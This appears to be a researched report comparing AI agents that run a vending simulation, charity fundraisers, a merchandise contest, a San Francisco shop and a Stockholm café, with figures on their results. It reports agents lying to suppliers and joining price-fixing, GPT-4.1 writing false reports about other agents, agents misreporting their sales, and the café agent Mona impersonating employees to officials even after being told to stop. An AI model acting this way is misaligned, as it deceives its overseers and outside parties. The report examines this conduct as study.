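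But honest models have also done very well. Andon Labs had not caught any GPT model lying to suppliers before GPT-6 Sol, and it says that GPT-6 Astra never lied. Among nine leading models whose conduct and scores it has published, the three honest ones, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, came first, sixth and last. An honest model raised the record by over $4,000 in September 2026, so models evidently don't need to invent quotes to bargain well.

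Opus 4.8 was the most honest Claude model in this period and one of the worst at making money, but its honesty explains at most part of its poor results. Its refusal to make up competing offers could account for some of its weak bargaining. It also paid scammers, left the machine empty and rewrote notes, none of which has anything to do with honesty. Andon Labs' comparison across effort settings shows that the same model could earn much more without starting to lie. A proper test would give one model the same instructions with and without a ban on lying, but Andon Labs has not published one.

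The instruction to do "whatever it takes" explains less of this than it might seem, because GPT-5.5 had the same goal as Opus 4.7 and behaved much better. GPT-5.5 did join some price-fixing in April, but by June it was refusing every invitation. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reported in April that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was publicising the contrast. He had an obvious interest in doing so, but Andon Labs' own findings support him.

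It is less clear how the models would behave with real suppliers and customers. Opus 4.8 often knew that it was in a simulation, and when it turned down a dishonest plan, it usually cited the risk of punishment rather than harm to others. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had written that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. A model that behaves badly because it thinks nobody is real might behave better in a real shop, while one that behaves well because it expects the simulation to punish it might behave worse. Real suppliers can also share information about a shop, and a customer who doesn't get a refund can complain to the card company or buy elsewhere. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, season, weather and price as factors in Vending-Bench 2 sales, but does not mention the shop's reputation.

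## Fundraising and selling in the AI Village, 2025 and 2026

Agents in the AI Village have to get money from strangers on the open internet, who can ignore them. AI Digest gave its agents the same fundraising task in April 2025 and April 2026. The 2025 agents raised $1,984, while the much more capable 2026 agents raised $510. Between the two fundraisers, AI Digest also had agents compete to sell merchandise to largely the same public.

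### The first fundraiser, spring 2025

Four agents started on 2 April 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. According to AI Digest, they chose Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements, after briefly discussing cost-effectiveness estimates from GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. They later added the Malaria Consortium for European donors who could not give to an American charity. They raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium.

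Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up a page on the fundraising website JustGiving, sent a press release, held a question-and-answer session, and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want their donations to do as much good as possible. It also opened a Twitter account that gained hundreds of followers. The account's most popular posts made up a parody in which the executives of a mosquito company panicked about donations to malaria prevention.

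The agents wasted much of the rest of their time. Several typed an email's subject into the recipient field, and o1 may never have managed to send an email. The agents could not open the files they shared with one another on Google Drive. They wrote so many planning documents and progress trackers that staff had to urge them to do something else. On the last day, they could not use either of their Twitter accounts.

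The agents raised about $8.27 per agent-hour over the fundraiser's 240 agent-hours. AI Digest's timeline lists 66 hours of running time instead of 60, which would lower the figure to about $7.52. Neither figure subtracts the cost of running the models or counts the time staff and viewers spent helping.

### What the model swaps show

According to AI Digest, GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o on 15 April, o3 replaced o1 on 16 April, and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 April.

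The best evidence about the models comes from before the last of these swaps, when two versions of Claude worked side by side. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried and failed to set up a JustGiving campaign while Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded. Both had the same tools, goal and audience, so the model was the main difference between them. Each made only one attempt, but Tekofsky reports that 3.5 Sonnet generally tried similar things to 3.7 Sonnet and did them worse. The task also mattered for income, because the agents could not collect donations without a page.

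The replacements are harder to judge. GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons the staff could not work out. GPT-4.1 kept running, but it wrote false reports about what the others were doing and abandoned tasks it had taken on, so the staff eventually asked it to pause. Reddit suspended o1 as a bot while it was collecting the points it needed to post in relevant forums. o3 made images for the campaign. Gemini 2.5 Pro got around the file-sharing problem by uploading a picture to a different service, LimeWire.

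None of the newer models overtook Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already had the donation page, the Twitter account and the followers. Each replacement had to start from scratch, and an agent that joins in the third or fourth week has less time to build an audience, so the result doesn't show that the newer models were less capable. The published totals are split by charity and not by agent or week, so they don't show whether donations rose after any of the swaps.

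### What viewers contributed

Viewers in the open group chat corrected mistakes the agents did not notice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to thank donors by email, because thanking people makes them more likely to give again. It wrote the message but made up the address. A person had to explain that the address was not real and that debugging would not get the email delivered.

Other viewers took up the agents' time by getting them to play Wordle, plan a four-day trip to Warsaw, build an arcade game, watch cat videos and write maths exercises in Spanish for someone's daughter. One persuaded them to try to set up a page on OnlyFans, a site best known for pornography. The agents worked only two hours a day, so a ten-minute favour took an agent a twelfth of its working day.

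Some of those favours may have brought in enough donations to justify the time they took. In her later comparison of the two fundraisers, Tekofsky writes that people watching the agents' progress were the main source of donations in 2025. A viewer whose holiday an agent had just planned had more reason to give than a stranger reading a press release. On the final day, 3.7 Sonnet was still emailing one person about an offer of one SOL, a unit of cryptocurrency. Without the chat, the agents would have had more time but fewer sympathetic viewers, so it is difficult to say what they would have raised.

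### The merchandise contest, summer 2025

From 26 June to 15 July 2025, four agents competed to make the most profit from an online shop. They used Printful, a company that prints each T-shirt or sticker after a customer orders it, so they did not have to buy stock. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) gives the following final results, which the staff took from the agents' Printful accounts. The last column is profit divided by revenue.

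| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 | 34% |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 | 21% |

Claude Opus 4, the newest model, won easily, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the oldest, beat both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With so few orders, a handful of fans could have changed the ranking of the last three.

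Opus 4 won mainly by publishing a great deal. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, Opus 4 found Telegraph, a site where anyone can post without registering, and published more than 25 articles there. Some contained dubious claims, such as a "mystery discount" of 38.5 per cent. o3 tested the checkout and published an article saying that the discount did not exist.

People helped here too. Viewers solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Opus 4 spent more than 75 minutes trying to create its shop before a viewer told it that the name was too long. But other viewers invented market news about a boom in squirrel merchandise, then Japanese bears, then goldfish, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped its own design and drew a bear. Gemini also spent days on problems that it blamed on software bugs but that mostly came from its own misclicks, until two staff members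 stepped in.

Most of the agents misjudged their own sales. o3 thought it had sold nothing when it had eight orders, and Gemini was surprised to learn that it had made any sales. Opus 4 thought it had far more orders than it did because it had misread a number in the browser's title bar. Some of these mistakes carried over into AI Digest's story of the goal, which a Claude model wrote from the agents' activity. It states that o3 made no sales and that Gemini never listed a product. AI Digest warns that such summaries may contain errors, and the Printful figures are more reliable.

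Printful also prevented a mistake that had cost Anthropic's office shop money. Gemini got stuck on one screen because the website would not let it price its shirts below Printful's own charge. Claudius, the agent running Anthropic's shop, had no such limit when it sold tungsten cubes at a loss.

The four shops made a combined profit of $255 in about 30 hours of running time. That is roughly $2 per agent-hour, a quarter of the rate at which the spring fundraiser collected donations. But customers spent $979, or about $8 per agent-hour, which is close to the fundraiser's rate. This may be a coincidence, but it is also what one would expect if the same small group of viewers paid in both cases. At least one customer was also in the chat, where they complained that they could not wear the extra-small shirt they had bought, the only size the shop offered.

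### The repeat in April 2026

AI Digest set the task again on 2 April 2026, a year after the first fundraiser began. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) includes the opening message, which asked the agents to see how far they could get this time. The four agents were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Village had more agents by then, but the staff left the others out so that the result could be compared with the first fundraiser's. The staff also recommended choosing a widely known charity, and the agents chose Doctors Without Borders.

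The agents produced far more than their predecessors had. They made a 29-page campaign site, two YouTube videos, a trivia game, a memory game about medical supplies, and a guide to getting employers to match donations. They also wrote a poem that would unlock when donations reached $500. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 joined for the last few days. Opus 4.7 wrote 33 posts, several of them to retract its own earlier claims.

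The total still grew slowly. AI Digest reported the final total. The other figures come from the agents' posts, including AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!* and the updates on the Effective Altruism Forum collected under an appeal by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Total raised | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | $65 | 2 |
| 7 April | $115 | 3 |
| 9 April | $205 | 5 |
| 10 April | $235 | 6 |
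| Mid-April | $320 | 12 |
| 24 April | $510 | 17 |

The average gift was $30. The page *Doctors Without Borders/Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF)* on Every.org, the website that handled most of the donations, lists $505 from 16 supporters against a goal of $5,000. The agents' total of $510 from 17 donors also included gifts made through the charity's own donation site, which probably explains the difference. The Every.org page also lists an event called NetHackathon X, which raised $1,050 for the same charity from 15 supporters. The agents found about as many donors as NetHackathon X, but their donors gave less than half as much on average.

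For the first 12 days, the agents had the wrong target. They had seen $232 on an old page by one of the 2025 agents and took it for the previous year's total. On 10 April, *FINAL COUNTDOWN* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), an update posted from Gemini 3.1 Pro's account on the programmers' site Dev.to, announced that the campaign had beaten the target with $235 and would end that afternoon. The campaign continued for another two weeks and raised more than half of its final total in that time. On 14 April the staff told the agents that the real figure was $1,984.

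The mistake probably did not reduce donations much. The agents had raised $300 by the start of 14 April, or about $37 per weekday worked. Over the remaining nine weekdays, with the right target, they raised $210, or about $23 a day. Early donations often come from people who already follow a project, so the agents may have had to work harder later because fewer likely donors remained. But nothing suggests that a higher target would have brought in much more money earlier.

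Viewers could no longer write in the chat, but the agents still had help from an active supporter called Minuteandone. GPT-5.4 had assumed it could not open a YouTube channel until Minuteandone told it otherwise. Minuteandone also suggested making a game, noticed that the links under the videos were cut off, and objected that a tool for generating thank-you letters was misleading because the letters did not come from the agents. The agents fixed the problems within minutes. The staff also pushed the agents to do something more creative than post links. The 2026 agents were therefore more independent than those of 2025, but not entirely on their own.

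Donations also fell well short of running costs. Binksmith puts the Village's 2026 costs at around $10,000 a month for more than 15 agents. At that average cost per agent, four agents working for 17 weekdays would have cost roughly $2,000, about four times what they raised.

### Why the agents appealed to other AIs

Most of the 2026 agents' promotion went to other AI agents. By then there were several websites where agents post and comment, including ClawPrint, a blogging platform with 37 writers. Opus 4.6 wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents on such sites were mostly having circular conversations among themselves, and made a note of which discussions to avoid. When it later compacted its memory, the note became a warning that the discussions could cause "context collapse within the simulation".

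An agent has no money of its own, so this kind of promotion works only if the agent that reads the appeal passes it on to a person. The agents adopted a slogan Minuteandone had suggested, "Tell your human to donate to MSF". One donor may have come through such a site. This person had earlier helped Gemini verify its account on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and gave shortly before the campaign closed.

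Tekofsky traces the agents' focus on other AIs to the week before the fundraiser, which they had spent interacting with agents outside the Village. The agents gave a different reason. In *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) wrote that the staff had told them not to contact people who had not asked to hear from them and not to post on websites that had shown no interest in their posts. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped a planned appeal on IndieHackers, a site for people who run small online businesses. Moderators at Hashnode, a blogging site, deleted another of its posts. The agents then turned "entirely" to platforms that welcomed them.

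On 14 April the staff gave the agents a tool for requesting permission to contact people. A bug deleted that day's requests, and the staff fixed it the next day. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) describes several requests that were still waiting for an answer, including ones for Reddit and the Effective Altruism Forum.

The approval test was also hard for a fundraiser to pass. Binksmith explains that the staff approve a message if it would provide substantial value to the recipient. A request for money rarely does. Agents can contact other AIs without permission, so the easiest audience to reach was the one that could not donate. The staff had good reason for the rules, since agents often overestimated how much people wanted to hear from them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 promoted the fundraiser on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader warned the agents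 that their comments might count as spam.

The agents also chose to spend time on work that was unlikely to reach donors. Kozobarich, who followed the campaign from outside, found that they worried people would not trust a fundraiser run by AI. They adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians" and built pages showing where the money went. Kozobarich accepts that outreach was difficult for them, but concludes that they put more effort into proving the campaign was trustworthy than into finding people to show it to. In the final days, GPT-5.4 went through dozens of pages changing "are raising money" to "raised money".

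### How large the fall was

The size of the fall depends on how many hours the agents worked in 2026. AI Digest's page for the goal covers Days 366 to 388 and lists 93 "agent hours". If the four agents had worked 93 hours in total, they would have raised $5.48 per agent-hour, only a third less than in 2025.

But AI Digest uses the label for the hours that the Village was running, without multiplying by the number of agents. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026) gives a total of 742 hours for a later goal that began with 22 agents. That goal ran eight hours a day for 90 weekdays, or 720 hours, which would be nearly 16,000 if multiplied by 22 agents.

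The figure of 93 hours also seems to include weekends, when the agents were not running. Days 366 to 388 are 23 calendar days, and the Village ran for four hours a day at the time, which makes 92 hours. The same discrepancy appears for a goal from October 2025. The timeline lists 46 hours, which matches 12 calendar days, while AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) lists 38, which matches the goal's ten weekdays.

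The 2026 fundraiser covered 17 weekdays, so the Village probably ran for about 68 hours, compared with about 60 in 2025. This fits Tekofsky's statement that the organisers aimed for a similar number of hours. Four agents working for 68 hours makes 272 agent-hours, and the two agents that joined at the end add at most about 24 more. In some posts, the agents wrote that 12 agents were running the campaign, but the opening message clearly shows that the others were not taking part.

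| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total raised | $1,984 | $510 | 74% |
| Per agent-hour (240 and 272) | $8.27 | $1.88 | 77% |
| Per agent-hour, if 93 were the 2026 total | $8.27 | $5.48 | 34% |
| Per calendar day (38 and 23 days) | $52 | $22 | 58% |

Donations per agent-hour therefore fell by about 77 per cent, slightly more than the total did. Donations per calendar day fell less, though still by more than half, because the first fundraiser spread its hours over more days. The daily figure may be the fairer measure, since a donation page can receive money while the agents are switched off, and a longer campaign gives more people time to find it.

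### Whether fewer viewers and less novelty explain it

Tekofsky attributes the fall mainly to people being less interested in following along in 2026. She thinks this was partly because viewers could no longer take part in the chat, and partly because AI agents were less of a novelty once people were using them at work. A similar loss of interest may have helped Anthropic's shop, where staff had begun to tire of haggling, but a fundraiser depends on people wanting to take part.

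Follower counts support the claim that the audience shrank. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained hundreds of Twitter followers in 2025, while GPT-5.4 barely reached ten in 2026. The difference reflects more than public interest, because Tekofsky also finds that Claude Sonnet models are much better at social media than GPT models. In 2026 the agents gave Twitter to GPT-5.4, while Sonnet 4.6 was writing jokes on a message board for agents. Tekofsky's recap does not include the number of donors in 2025, so it is unclear whether fewer people gave, gifts were smaller, or both.

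A fundraiser can easily raise less with better agents if fewer people see it. Its income is the number of people who see it, times the share who give, times the average gift. If 1,000 people see an appeal, 5 per cent give, and the average gift is $40, it raises $2,000. If better agents double the share who give but only 125 people see the appeal, it raises $500. Videos and games can increase the share who give, but they bring in few extra visitors if nobody is allowed to send out the link.

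Closing the chat may have mattered less than Tekofsky suggests. AI Digest had also closed it to viewers during the merchandise contest, after the false news about squirrels and bears. The editors' notes in Gemini 2.5 Pro's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* explain that they wanted to see what the agents would do without advice. The agents kept selling, so viewers did not need to talk to them to buy. But the chat had been open only a few days earlier, and people who had got to know the agents there may have stayed around.

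The organisers' explanation also leaves out two changes they made themselves. One was to restrict how the agents could contact people. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could send a press release and post on the Effective Altruism Forum without asking. In 2026, the agents had to avoid unsolicited outreach and, later, wait for approval. This would have reduced donations even if the public had been as curious as before.

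The charity also changed. In 2025, the agents chose Helen Keller International based on GiveWell's estimates, which was likely to appeal to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2026, the staff recommended Doctors Without Borders. The reader who warned the agents about spam also pointed out that they had not explained why this charity was relevant to the forum. A well-known charity should help with the general public, but the agents were barely allowed to approach them. If the Village's regular followers cared about cost-effectiveness, the change may have put off some of the people most likely to give.

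Nobody can separate these causes, because the staff changed the chat, the outreach rules and the suggested charity in the same campaign, a year after the novelty had begun to fade. Fewer hours or weaker computer skills are unlikely to have caused the fall, because the agents worked at least as many hours as before and were much better at using computers. Tekofsky does not think the 2025 models were better fundraisers either. She describes the Village as a field experiment and points out that nobody can repeat the first fundraiser run by AI agents.

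### Selling and earning after the fundraiser

AI Digest gave each agent its own goal to pursue from 6 July to 6 November 2026. Claude Fable 5 sold merchandise, including T-shirts with foxes on them, and made its first sale within ninety minutes. In the 2025 contest, Claude Opus 4 had reported its first sale on the third day, after more than five hours of running time. Fable 5 was faster at opening a shop and finding a buyer, although the buyer may well have been one of the Village's followers. AI Digest's account doesn't give Fable 5's total sales or profit, so its business results can't be compared with Opus 4's.

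Gemini 3.5 Flash also made merchandise, some of which mocked an academic by name for a disproved thesis. On 8 October the staff called this rude and told it to take the products down, which it did within hours.

The staff still approved only some requests to contact people. In November, they took less than three minutes to approve Claude Opus 5.5's request to tell a researcher about an error in a paper. They refused other requests, including two from DeepSeek-V3.2 that they called unwelcome. The difference fits Binksmith's test, since a researcher benefits from learning about an error.

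Agents still sometimes misreported their earnings. On 4 November, GPT-5.6 Sol reported an overnight gain of about 88 units from betting on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Four minutes later it checked every bet, found 20 losses that were missing from the site's list of payouts, and corrected the figure to a loss of 98. In the 2025 contest, staff had to tell o3 that it had made eight sales.

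## A staffed shop and a café run by AI, April 2026 to now

In April 2026, while agents in the AI Village were repeating their fundraiser, Andon Labs opened two businesses that had to pay for premises and staff. An agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and an agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. By September the shop had used up about $40,000 of its $100,000 budget. The café took more than $5,700 in its first weeks, but had little of its budget left by then.

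### A lease, a budget and two employees

Andon Labs had decided that running vending machines was too easy for the newest models, according to its launch post, quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month on a shop in Cow Hollow, a well-off district with plenty of foot traffic. It then gave the AI agent Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and the goal of making a profit. NBC News reports that it also gave Luna a list of tasks to do before opening, such as hiring someone to run the shop day to day, choosing what to sell and ordering stock.

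Luna found painters on Yelp and a contractor to put up shelves. It held about 20 job interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each and turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It hired two full-time workers, and by the summer it had three. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay regardless of the shop's results.

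The shop opened on 1 April, selling candles, books, board games and art prints. Customers tell Luna what they want to buy over a corded phone, then pay on an iPad. When a reporter from SFGate, a local news site, asked for an Olipop, a brand of soft drink, Luna apologised for not selling lollipops. The reporter was not allowed to buy the drink from the clerk instead.

Luna handles orders, prices, schedules and suppliers, mostly without asking anyone. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that it consults a human "Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. Separate software checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule.

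### What the shop has lost

The published figures measure different things, and the last one has no label.

| Date in 2026 | Published figure | Luna's model |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening | $100,000 budget | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Late April | About $13,000 lost | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| August | $61,200 left | Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 |
| September | About $60,000 left | Not reported |
| By 2 December | $26,247.21 on the shop's screen | Claude Fable 5.2 |

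The April loss comes from NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*, and the August balance comes from Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. The September balance comes from SFGate, as quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which retells a New York Times report, says the shop was "down $62,000" after four months. But Ynetnews reports a balance of $61,200 and a loss of nearly $39,000, and SFGate's later figure is consistent with that. Entrepreneur probably mistook the money left for the money lost.

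The December figure comes from a photograph with KQED's podcast episode *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026). It shows the shop's iPad with a button labeled $26,247.21. If this is the balance, the shop has lost at least $11,000 a month since September, faster than before. It could also be total sales since April, or about $110 a day, because the shop has screens that show its sales to the dollar, according to SFGate.

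### Rent, wages and the break-even point

In May, Luna estimated that the shop cost about $14,300 a month to run and brought in $6,000 to $8,000, Observer reported. Rent is $7,500 of the cost. The remaining $6,800 is about what two full-time workers would earn at just under $20 an hour, so the estimate probably leaves out the cost of the goods.

Luna had also calculated that the shop needed to make about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian retelling of an April Bloomberg report. Rent and wages of $14,300 a month come to $477 a day, so $500 would cover little else. If the goods cost half their selling price, the shop would have to take about $950 a day. Luna estimated that it was taking $200 to $270.

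No published source separates the cost of fitting out the shop from its trading losses, but the totals suggest that Luna's account didn't pay for everything. From April to mid-August, rent and wages at Luna's estimated rates would have come to $64,000 to $68,000, and sales to about $31,500, a shortfall of $33,000 to $37,000. The balance had fallen by $38,800, which leaves at most about $6,000 for the painters, furniture, mural and opening stock. That seems too little. Andon Labs may have paid some of these costs itself, or sales may have been higher than Luna thought.

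The shop's account almost certainly leaves out the cost of running the model, which SFGate found far exceeded the shop's revenue. If SFGate is right, the account would have lost more than $14,300 a month, or over $64,000 by mid-August, had it paid for the model as well as rent and wages. The shop's full loss is therefore probably much larger than the fall in its account balance.

Ynetnews reports that Petersson blames the losses on Luna's lenient management and lack of business intuition. Leniency can account for only a small part of the losses. Entrepreneur counts 27 late arrivals by employees. If each one closed the shop for two hours of an eight-hour day, the lost sales would come to about $1,600 at Luna's estimate of $230 a day. Even if the shop had opened on time every day, sales of $230 would not have covered the rent of $250 a day.

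The choice of goods and the number of buyers matter more. When the SFGate reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon, nobody else was in the shop, and the reporter found little that anyone would need. When a journalist from *IEEE Spectrum* arrived about an hour into a clerk's shift, two customers had come in, and both had left with free pins and stickers without buying anything. These are only two visits, but they fit the low sales figures.

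At the start, Luna expected to make a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, and they were right. They told Observer they hoped to keep Luna running for the whole three-year lease. The rent alone is $270,000 over that time, so they will have to add money unless the shop's results improve a great deal.

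### The models behind Luna

Petersson told KTVU that Andon Labs would change models as new ones came out and "try to always use the best model available". It has changed Luna's model at least three times but has not published the dates. Luna ran on Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened. Andon Labs' announcement of the dismissal, reproduced in Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!* (2026), says that Luna was running on Opus 4.8 at the time. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, names Sonnet 4.6, probably because it was the launch model. News Anyway reports that Luna was running on Fable 5 during an incident in July.

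The order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is uncertain. News Anyway places the dismissal before the July incident, which would make Fable 5 the later model. KQED dates the dismissal to August, the month Andon Labs announced it. If KQED is right, Andon Labs went back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic made all the models known to have run Luna. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 earned less than the older Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' own vending simulation, so Andon Labs was evidently not choosing models by their scores in it.

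The sales and balance figures show no gain after any of these changes. If the shop had about $87,000 in late April, it lost roughly $7,000 a month until mid-August, and it used at least three models in that time. It then lost about $1,200 between the August and September reports. The smaller loss could reflect better trading, a rounded figure, or a rent payment that fell just outside the interval. Nobody ran the old and new models side by side, and a different model would still have had the same lease and mostly the same stock.

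### Empty shifts and unwanted stock

Luna failed to arrange staff for the shop's opening, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*. Staffing gaps kept the shop closed for three days in its first weeks. Luna also scheduled too few people for busy weekend shifts, then changed the schedule after discussing it with staff. By August it had approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop.

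It also bought badly. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle, and it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale. An agent that overbuys a popular drink in the simulation can sell the surplus later, but surplus toilet seat covers are harder to sell in a gift shop.

Other mistakes came from Luna's poor grasp of its situation. When an employee who had forgotten her credit card asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send it through Venmo, although it had no Venmo account. Claudius had also invented a Venmo account a year earlier. Luna posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel and often messaged staff late at night. It also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the shop floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up.

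The staff dealt with much of this by using their own judgement. Felix, the clerk whom *IEEE Spectrum* interviewed, sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. He also called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off. Another employee, Kaia Rivera, told the *New York Times*, "I have to boss the boss". The workers therefore did some of the managing that Luna was supposed to do, and the shop would probably have done worse with less experienced staff.

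### The dismissal

After the shop opened, Luna wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it. One employee was then late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan writes that Luna spent months issuing warnings and arranging extra training. In the New York Times account, as retold by Entrepreneur, Luna answered every late arrival with some version of "no worries". Both accounts could be partly true if Luna gave the warnings later, but they give very different impressions of how hard it tried to stop the lateness.

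The employee tested Luna in other ways. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes the employee asking to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. On another occasion, Luna told the employee to "STOP" because nobody else was there to look after the shop.

Andon Labs then stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for its policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended a formal warning. According to IBTimes UK, it recommended dismissal only after a further request to think more carefully about whether the person suited the job. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna then quickly recommended a replacement who may have been underqualified and had already missed one interview.

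Luna needed two prompts to make the recommendation, and the second came close to suggesting the answer. Andon Labs later replayed the situation with seven leading models and said that most would have done the same. This comparison is better controlled than anything else from the shop because only the model changed. But it covers a decision that Luna reached only after people had raised the question, and Petersson acknowledged that a human manager would have raised it months earlier.

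The newer model, Fable 5, was no stricter. In July, an employee told Luna they would be half an hour late, and Luna replied "no stress, get here safe". The employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded no issue.

Andon Labs says poor memory is one of the main causes of Luna's mistakes, because information drops out of its context window. That explains the lost policy, but not why Luna preferred a warning after it had found the policy again, or why it was so relaxed about a late opening it had just learned about. The reluctance to disappoint people, which cost Claudius money in discounts, may explain those better.

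Petersson told the *New York Times* he found it promising that the agent cared about employees' well-being. But he told *Inc.* that developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless in pursuit of goals, which could make AI managers worse to work for.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Café opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026). *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the café's AI manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* gives the version as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Andon Labs gave Mona the lease, and Mona drew up a list of tasks that included registering a food business and paying a $13,000 deposit. Mona hired two baristas, set the menu and negotiated with suppliers.

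The café took 10,000 Swedish kronor (about $1,070) in its first week. After 14 days the total was 44,000 kronor (about $4,660), according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Takings more than tripled from the first week to the second, but two unusual deals helped, bringing in over a quarter of the fortnight's total. One customer paid $952 for 300 vouchers so that he could give away coffee, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The café still had to make the 300 coffees, which it had sold for about $3.17 each.

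Sales then slowed. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), a version of an Associated Press report from early May, puts sales since opening at more than $5,700. The café had taken more than $500 a day in its second week, but only roughly $100 to $260 a day after that, depending on when the reporters got the total. Less than $5,000 of the original budget remained.

That balance doesn't show how much the café lost by trading. If the $13,000 deposit came out of the budget, it may be a large share of the spending, and a landlord would normally return it at the end of a lease. None of these accounts gives the rent or the baristas' wages, so there is no break-even estimate like Luna's.

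Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a columnist's visit in June, when the café was open. With so little money left in May, the café must have started to cover its costs or received more money. No sales or profit figures since May appear to have been published, so nobody outside Andon Labs can tell which.

Most of Mona's mistakes involved ordering. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. One of these arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. Mona also placed ten orders with one disposables supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes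 for the sandwiches because fresh ones spoiled too fast. The baristas displayed these purchases to customers on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame" (Andon Labs, quoted in Willison, 2026).

According to Newser, Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited context window, saying that Mona completely forgets old orders once they drop out of it. This fits the ten repeated orders. Always showing Mona a list of open orders could have prevented them, much as seeing the purchase price helped Claudius. The eggs have a different cause, because an agent that remembered every order could still overlook the missing stove.

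Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing authority under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. After staff told it to stop, it wrote again under another employee's name. It had either forgotten the instruction or read it too narrowly.

### Why neither business continues the office shop

Claudius had no rent or clerks to pay at Anthropic's office, so the shop came out roughly ahead whenever it sold a drink for more than it had paid. Luna, which runs Andon Market, owes $250 a day in rent. If each agent sold $7,000 of goods in a month at twice what they cost, the two would have traded equally well, but the office shop would be $3,500 ahead and Andon Market, with running costs of $14,300, would be $10,800 behind.

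The office shop also had customers who walked past it every day, knew what it was and could ask for what they wanted. Claudius could learn from their requests what would sell before it bought anything. Luna had to guess what strangers on the street might like, so it was more likely to end up with a shelf of unsold candles. Andon Market would have lost money even if it had matched Claudius's $408.75 day, which was well above Luna's estimated daily sales.

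The effect of publicity on the new businesses is hard to measure. Reporters and curious visitors come to see an AI manager, and some buy something while others take a free sticker and leave. The startup that paid to name a pastry was probably buying a share of the attention, which an ordinary café on the same street could not have sold it.

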